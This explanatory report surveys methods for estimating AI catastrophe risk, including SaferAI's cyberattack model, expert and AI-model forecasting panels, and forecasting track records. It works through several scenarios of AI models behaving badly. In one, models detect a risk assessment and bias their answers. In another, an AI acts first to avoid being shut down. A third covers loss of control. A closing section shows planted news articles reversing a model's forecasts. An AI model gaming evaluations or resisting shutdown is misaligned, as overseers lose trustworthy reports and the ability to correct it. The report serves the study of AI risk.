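Feedback made the mistake worse in one panel. The only Opus expert to start from the right figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after learning that the others' estimates were much lower. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its figure and explained that the others had probably mixed up two quantities. Delphi feedback can spread a misunderstanding as easily as it corrects one, so someone should read the experts' reasons before averaging their estimates.

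The same researchers also repeated a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 with high warming, the median estimate was about 65 mm for both models and 120 mm for the human experts. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. Disagreement was greatest for distant dates and large changes, and forecasts about advanced AI often involve both.

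### What the totals can miss

A sum over nine scenarios leaves out every attack outside them. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current estimates might therefore be lower bounds. SaferAI's selection favours attacks that resemble past ones, which is a serious limitation for advanced AI. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

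Other simplifications push the estimates up. SaferAI assumes that attackers can get round any safeguards on the AI model, and it does not include the new defences that companies might adopt in response. So the estimate for each scenario could be too high, even if the total across scenarios is too low.

Rare disasters also make risks hard to estimate. Suppose 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average cost is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme cases separately, but they have not yet done so.

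The factors may also be related in ways the simulation misses. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack must succeed at five steps, and each step is equally likely to be fairly hard, with a 50% chance of success, or fairly easy, with a 90% chance. The average is 70%, so if the steps are independent, the attack has a 17% chance of success. If the steps are always either all hard or all easy, the overall chance is 31%. SaferAI captures some of this by linking its estimates to benchmark results and using one expert's estimates at a time, but each factor still varies independently within an expert's ranges. Estimating every connection would be a lot of work, since ten factors have 45 pairs.

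The benchmarks differ from real attacks. For example, SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for tricking people into giving away passwords, so it used hacking tasks as a rough guide. The workshop participants considered benchmarks better at showing that AI has an ability than at showing how likely or harmful its use would be. A benchmark also becomes less useful once AI models can solve every task, because the curve ends there and much more capable models get the same risk estimate.

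Experiments that compare attackers with and without AI would provide better evidence. But they are expensive, their results go out of date when new models appear, and nobody can run a realistic one with a government's best hackers.

Agreement between human and simulated experts does not show that either is right. In Lorenz and Fritz's repeat of SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5 percentage points of those from one of the two human groups. But the two human groups' estimates were nearly 17 points apart, so GPT-5.1's could not have been close to both. Language models are also trained on much of what experts write, so they may make the same mistakes.

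The best way to check a risk model would be to use it to predict something observable. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before experiments on attackers' use of AI, and comparing their models with data on real attacks. One of their models predicts substantially more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. If security companies saw no such increase, that would be good evidence against the model. An increase would be weaker evidence for it, because AI, attackers and defences are all changing at once.

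### Who should make the estimates?

Jackson and colleagues published their report on the workshop in September 2026. The 22 participants worked on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. Several of the report's authors work at SaferAI, so they are not neutral about its methods, but the report discusses the methods' weaknesses at length.

The participants considered specialists who understand both the subject and AI the most valid source of estimates, but such people are scarce. Skilled forecasters could replace some of these specialists because they are used to working with probabilities. However, it is unclear whether forecasters can judge technical questions, such as how much an AI model would help with one step of an attack.

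Some participants worried that there was too little evidence that simulated experts work, but there was also strong interest in testing them, because human experts are slow and expensive. The report raises the problem of circularity, since language models would be estimating the dangers of systems much like themselves. More capable models might recognise that they are in a risk assessment and give biased answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate simulated one.

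The report favours combining simulated experts with human oversight, and comparing several risk models instead of relying on one. Two models with very different totals can still identify the same measures as the most helpful. In the invented example, a measure that halves the chance of a successful attack prevents more damage than one that cuts the damage from each attack by a tenth, however many attackers there are. Comparisons like this can be made without some of the least reliable estimates.

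Human oversight has to be thorough to be useful. In SaferAI's study, one cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated experts' estimates of uplift for implausible values. A misreading like the one about ransoms could pass this check, because $165,000 is a plausible ransom. It would probably be better to have people check how the simulated experts understood each question, and to reserve scarce specialists for the quantities on which different language models disagree most.

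The method is hardest to apply to AI systems that escape human control. Murray and colleagues intend it to cover this risk, along with biological weapons and large-scale manipulation, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control has no baseline without AI to compare against. It also lacks a standard list of steps like MITRE ATT&CK, so experts would have to agree on how it might happen before they could estimate its parts.

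## What probabilities do panels and AI systems give to an AI catastrophe?

Since 2022, groups of people and AI systems have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at from 0.01% to more than 20%. Much of this range comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Estimates are closer together when it means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. In 2026, the median expert on a large panel gave a 2% chance of AI causing this by 2050, and the median estimate from four leading AI models was 6%.

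### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and their written reasons for them, partly in teams. Prizes went to those whose reasons helped other people forecast better.

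Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted them most accurately earned the highest scores.

The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median of the 30 AI experts was 12%. For human extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

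Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they did not expect events to prove them wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

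The format may partly explain why more participants didn't change their minds. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates they knew only by username. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Live conversations in smaller groups might have been more persuasive.

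Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about what advanced AI would do than about when it would arrive. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, superforecasters had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and experts at 2%, about nine times as high. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they raised their estimates of extinction by 2100 to 1% and 6%, still a sixfold gap.

Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and people would defend themselves. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger. Others thought people would give AI control of these systems because it would run them much more efficiently. They added that an AI system might act first to stop people from shutting it down, and might need to succeed only once.

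Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. The fifth of AI experts with the best scores gave a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, instead of 12%. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, because that fifth contained only five people and nobody knows whether people with this skill forecast the distant future more accurately. Superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, which may only show that they often compare forecasts within a small community.

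### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's 339 members as coming from industry, academia and policy. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked these experts about catastrophe and also surveyed superforecasters and members of the public.

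According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are less than half those given by the tournament's AI experts. The institute asked different people, so the difference does not show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to catastrophic risks.

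The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

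The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

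The panel considered a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In 2022 superforecasters had been far less worried about catastrophe than AI experts, but on this question they gave the higher figure. They seem to think AI is likely to do serious damage but doubt that it will kill hundreds of millions of people.

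Some of the panel's other forecasts will be easier to check. People in the United States told the FBI in 2025 that they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime. The median expert predicted that reported losses would reach $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid.

### Forecasts from AI models

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. With only one model allowed from each family, it uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

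The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a forecasting system that runs every week. Each AI model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the sources it relied on most. A dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

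On 10 September 2026, the models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These figures imply that the risk is highest from 2031 to 2050, at an average of about 0.3% a year, and falls to about 0.1% a year from 2051 to 2100.

For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two average 6% and neither exceeds 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore the only model close to the human experts' 2%, and the forecast from Fable 5.1, made by the same company, was at least three times Opus 5's. With so few models, replacing one could move the median noticeably even if nothing in the world had changed.

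The models also estimate how the risk depends on AI capabilities. Each one predicts the highest index score six months ahead, then repeats its risk forecasts assuming the score is higher or lower than predicted. In September their median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score it had given a 25% chance of being exceeded, its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%. The expert panel's forecasts differ far more between its two scenarios, but those scenarios describe very different worlds in 2030, whereas this test assumes only a somewhat better AI model in six months.

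*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) used a simpler method on many more models. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models, without web access, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and did not specify a time frame. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the question in the survey had a median of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

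### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reports the most alarming figures. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 areas of AI risk over three rounds. Each expert rated only the areas they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

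The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas, assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. In a second scenario, where governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the mean fell to 12% for both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, and to 11% for the concentration of power. The researchers did not specify these efforts, so each expert may have imagined a different set of measures.

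 Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no area fell below 5%.

These percentages alone do not give an overall risk, because the areas overlap and one disaster could set off another. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 areas were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring a high one.

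The study's definition of a catastrophe also included events much less dramatic than the word suggests. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, which published the scale, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. It had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. If an expert counted losses over the full five years, a risk that cost just over $20 billion a year would qualify.

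The method may have raised the figures too. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might put 20 on each, which would give catastrophe a 20% chance. People who agree to take a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey.

### How much of the conflict comes from definitions

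The Delphi figures in the table are means and the others are medians.

| Respondents | Date | Harm caused by AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050, 2.13% by 2100 |
| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 12% by 2100 |
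| Panel experts | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Four AI models (AIRO) | September 2026 | At least 10% of humanity dies | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Panel experts | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 70% by 2050 |
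| Members of the public | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 35% by 2050 |
| 272 Delphi experts | September–November 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society | At least 10% by 2030 in each of 18 risk areas |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5%, no deadline |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10%, no deadline |

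The panel's answers show most clearly how much the threshold matters, because the same experts rated both disasters in one survey. The median expert gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 and a 2% chance of the larger one. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, over 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, so the Delphi experts' estimate of 10% or more is compatible with the panel's 0.3% by 2030.

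The choice between means and medians matters as well. The AI researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, since they have firmer views or more practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

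Different definitions do not fully explain the difference between the panel's and the Delphi study's forecasts. The panel's experts gave even odds that the smaller disaster, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying their 62% chance of the disaster by 2050 by a quarter gives roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Some of this gap may come from the Delphi study's broader definition of harm and its use of means, but its experts were probably more pessimistic too.

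The strongest evidence of real disagreement comes from a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people with opposing views to forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave it a 20% probability, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Neither group's forecast is clearly more reliable. The experts may have entered the field because they were already worried, and Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress more than experts have.

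### Whether the machines' forecasts are independent

The AI models may partly be repeating human estimates. Their training data probably include published surveys of experts, and AIRO's models can look up other surveys. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

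The models' close agreement supports this. Their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' (a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points against 23), and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates. But more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Simple copying would not obviously produce that pattern, although better models may also have memorized more of the literature warning about AI risk.

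AIRO's forecasts are close to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who used almost the same definition. The models gave 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the experts had given 0.35%, 5% and 12%. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models gave 19% and the tournament's experts 20%. The models may have drawn on the tournament's results, which have been public since 2023 and are an obvious source for a model researching this question. The similarity could also be a coincidence or the result of similar reasoning. The models' forecasts were less close to the panel's more recent figures, which were also public.

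If the models did start from the tournament's figures, averaging their forecasts with those of human experts would count the same 30 people's opinions twice. The institute could check for this by running the same models with published risk estimates removed from their search results. Kauk proposes the stricter test of withholding such estimates from a model's training data. AIRO's own published forecasts are a further complication, because the models can find them when they search again the following week.

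## How far can forecasts of AI progress and rare disasters be trusted?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would learn to do difficult things, so their forecasts of AI progress deserve less trust than their forecasts of elections or prices. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are even harder to judge, because there are too few such events to score them against. Indirect tests can expose some poor forecasts, but they cannot show which estimate of the risk is right.

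### The record on AI progress

The 2022 persuasion tournament asked about AI test scores as well as catastrophes. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
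|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The two groups were too optimistic about some technologies. Both expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

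Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has made the same mistake more recently. In August 2025, Todd, a panel member, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most forecasters gave lower figures. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that about three-quarters of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or less by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming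 test. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Even short-range forecasts went out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

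Todd concludes from 18 months of such results that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would take six months tended to take six to 18. Their biggest predictions have yet to be resolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true.

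Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, whose forecasts of the year's best benchmark scores erred in both directions. Their median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. They were too low on the hacking benchmark Cybench (62% against 82%) and too high on a software engineering benchmark (88% against 80.9%). Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, an unusually fast view of progress. Even so, they expected three leading AI companies to reach only $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

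Older forecasts also have a mixed record. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the predictions of 352 AI scientists surveyed in 2016 were about right overall on 32 milestones. In an earlier Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in economic indicators.

### Why forecasters missed a Millennium Prize solution

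The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In summer 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. In September, OpenAI solved one by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

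One explanation is that forecasters relied on base rates from a time when only people worked on these problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland reasons that the problems had existed for about 100 years on average and that people had solved one. But he gave AI a 40% chance of solving one or substantially helping to solve one by 2030, about twice the panel's median. He based this mainly on a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from a solution. OpenAI's solution came about 20 months after the remark.

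The wording of the question matters too. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. The institute cannot accept the September 2026 result before late 2028, so the 2% forecast will probably score well even though AI solved the problem in time. The 5% forecast would be equally defensible if its question required the institute's acceptance.

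Another source of error is the scale on which people extend a trend. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40% a year later. Continuing at the same pace in log-odds for another nine months gives 90%, close to the actual 94%, without assuming any acceleration. But OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at almost the same time as the 2% starting point, and starting the trend from 24% gives only 54%. Using the right scale helps, but a forecast based on two points can change greatly depending on which starting score is used.

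Chance may explain part of the record. An event with a 5% probability should happen one time in 20, and Alexander notes that some experts think there is nothing to explain. The solution of the Millennium problem is evidence for a forecast of 50% over one of 5%, but only by 10 to 1. People also remember and repeat the most surprising misses, so forecasts about the Millennium problem are not a random sample.

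The questions also overlap heavily, because all four results depended on the same improvement in language models. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities in the table would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which would rule out bad luck. If an olympiad gold medal would always have come with the three test scores, the chance of all four was 2.3%, the same as for the gold medal alone. The results favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if the questions are independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they are that closely linked. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* warns that treating related questions as independent overstates the significance of a result.

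A lucky forecaster can also look skilled when the answers to many questions are linked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster who guesses the winner of a US election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. This person has a 50% chance of being right, and is more likely to top a benchmark than someone who forecasts honestly. Company leaders who bet on rapid AI progress may likewise owe part of their good record to one correct bet.

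Even so, luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because forecasters erred in the same direction in three studies that began in different years. Superforecasters have begun to adjust their forecasts. In spring 2026, they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

### Does faster progress mean greater risk?

If faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, people who underestimate progress will tend to underestimate the risk. The expert panel's median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. If we ignore the possibilities in between, someone who raises their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1.8% to 3.4%. That increase is far too small to explain why one group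 of worried experts said 20% and a group of sceptics said 0.12%. Most of that gap must come from different views about what advanced AI would do.

Forecasters may also have underestimated AI's dangerous capabilities. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many had not expected AI to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. The rating is more relevant to catastrophe than a mathematics score, but it measures what a model can do, not how many people try to use it for an attack.

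But AI's effects on society have often lagged behind its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The survey's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Mayland argues that AI's capabilities grow faster than people put them to use, because regulation and physical obstacles slow adoption. This argument is stronger for self-driving cars than for cyberattacks, which don't require regulatory approval.

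The record therefore justifies raising estimates that assumed slow progress, but not multiplying every estimate of catastrophe by the size of forecasters' errors on benchmarks.

### Why rare events resist scoring

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and the true rate is 1%. The Brier score barely separates such small probabilities. The log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is more sensitive to them. The better forecaster's expected lead per question is:

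0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.023 − 0.009 = 0.014

The first term is the large gain in the rare cases when a disaster happens, and the second is the small loss each time one does not. The total lead over all the questions equals the logarithm of the odds by which the results favour one forecaster over the other. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total lead of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing this by the unrounded lead per question gives 213 questions.

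Even then, the result depends heavily on luck. Each disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster by 10, and each question without one lowers them by about 1%. Reaching 20 to 1 after 213 questions requires at least three disasters, and the chance of three or more is only 36%. The chance of no disasters is 12%, and the results would then favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. The number of questions needed grows quickly for rarer events, reaching about 2,100 to separate a correct forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

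Forecasts of AI catastrophes cannot be tested against hundreds of independent cases, and disasters AI might cause in different areas would share causes. Forecasters' records on rare events in other fields, such as bank failures, could show whether they handle small probabilities well, but not whether they understand AI.

A forecaster's record on rare events can be misleading, because someone who dismisses every possible disaster will look accurate until one occurs. In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

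### What indirect tests can reveal

Short-term indicators are earlier events that might lie on the path to a disaster, such as benchmark results or security incidents. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, which would show within a few years who understands AI progress. Sempere (2023) explains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that when a concept is too vague for one question, forecasters can combine several overlapping questions into an index. This takes more work and still does not capture every concept fully. Indicators can also disappear. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so one question in the survey of 421 people was never resolved.

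An indicator can help decide between two views of catastrophe only if the views predict different results for it. If a worried expert gives a milestone an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 60%, reaching the milestone favours the worried expert's view by only 4 to 3. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark scores could not show which group was right about the more distant future.

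Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for dates after 2030, rewards people for predicting what another careful group will say. If that group is trying to find the truth and nobody can collude, a person's best guess at the group's answer should be close to their own best estimate. This no longer holds when the person thinks the group is biased. An expert who believes a risk is 12% but expects superforecasters to say 2% does best by predicting 2%.

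The method can identify people who have worked hard and understand other people's reasoning, but it cannot detect an error that the groups share, because it scores forecasts against the other group's answer instead of the truth. If the organisers had scored the olympiad question this way in 2022, they would have rewarded people for predicting the superforecasters' 2.3%. The weakness is worse for AI forecasters, since copies of the same language model could predict one another's answers almost perfectly whatever the real risk.

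Consistency tests check whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. For example, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2050, and the chance of extinction cannot exceed the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies. Tests can also use conditional forecasts, since the probability of extinction must be at least the probability of AGI multiplied by the probability of extinction if AGI arrives. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% assuming AGI by 2070. Anyone who gave both answers would contradict themselves if they put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 22.5%. The organisers would have to check each person's answers separately, because group medians can conflict even when every member is consistent.

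Consistency tests can be scored immediately, even on questions about 2100, and an AI forecaster can easily answer hundreds of related questions. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but passing doesn't prove that the answers are accurate. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.01% chance by 2050 and 0.02% by 2100 is just as consistent as someone who says 20% and 40%. An AI system could also learn to make its answers consistent without learning anything about the risk.

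### Does short-term accuracy carry over to decades?

Forecasts of a given event are usually less accurate the earlier people make them, as was true even of superforecasters in IARPA's tournament. niplav found the same general pattern in data from Metaculus and another forecasting site, PredictionBook. But across different questions, niplav found almost no correlation between time range and accuracy. This may be because people choose easier or slower-moving subjects when they write long-range questions. These records therefore do not provide a reliable rate of decline in accuracy to extrapolate over decades.

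The persuasion tournament offers the most direct evidence on whether short-term skill can identify the best long-term forecasters of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Choosing the most accurate people would therefore not have given a clearly higher or lower estimate of risk. Nobody knows yet which estimates for 2100 are right, so short-term skill may still help over longer periods. Luck also strongly affected the accuracy scores, because only 38 questions had been resolved.

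Professional credentials do not reliably indicate who will forecast well. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts research, begun by Philip Tetlock in the 1980s, in which specialists predicted political and economic events barely better than chance. In the persuasion tournament, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Pooling forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It did not clearly beat an algorithm that extended existing trends, but catastrophes have no such trends to extend.

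More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

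## How could machines mislead the group?

A machine that usually forecasts well can still mislead a group. People may defer to it, its training or its maker's interests may bias its answers, outsiders may plant false evidence for it to find, and its published forecasts may change the events they describe. Of these risks, planted evidence has the clearest experimental support. In tests from 2026, reading one fabricated news article led a model to reverse 74–82% of the forecasts that the article contradicted.

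### When people defer to the machine

If ten people see a machine's estimate and all move most of the way towards it, their average adds little information to that estimate, and they share any error in it.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how much advice changes people's forecasts by letting them make a forecast, see advice and then revise. When people saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast only 35% of the weight in their final one. If both systems were 10 points too high, someone who had started with the right answer would end up 6.5 points too high. A human expert had about as much influence as a single AI system, but one AI system can advise every member of a group.

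Agreement between machines can also make people too confident. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people judged income slightly more accurately with advice from three AI systems than with advice from one (73.7% against 70.6%), but advice from five was not significantly better than advice from one. People usually became more confident after receiving advice, regardless of how many systems gave it.

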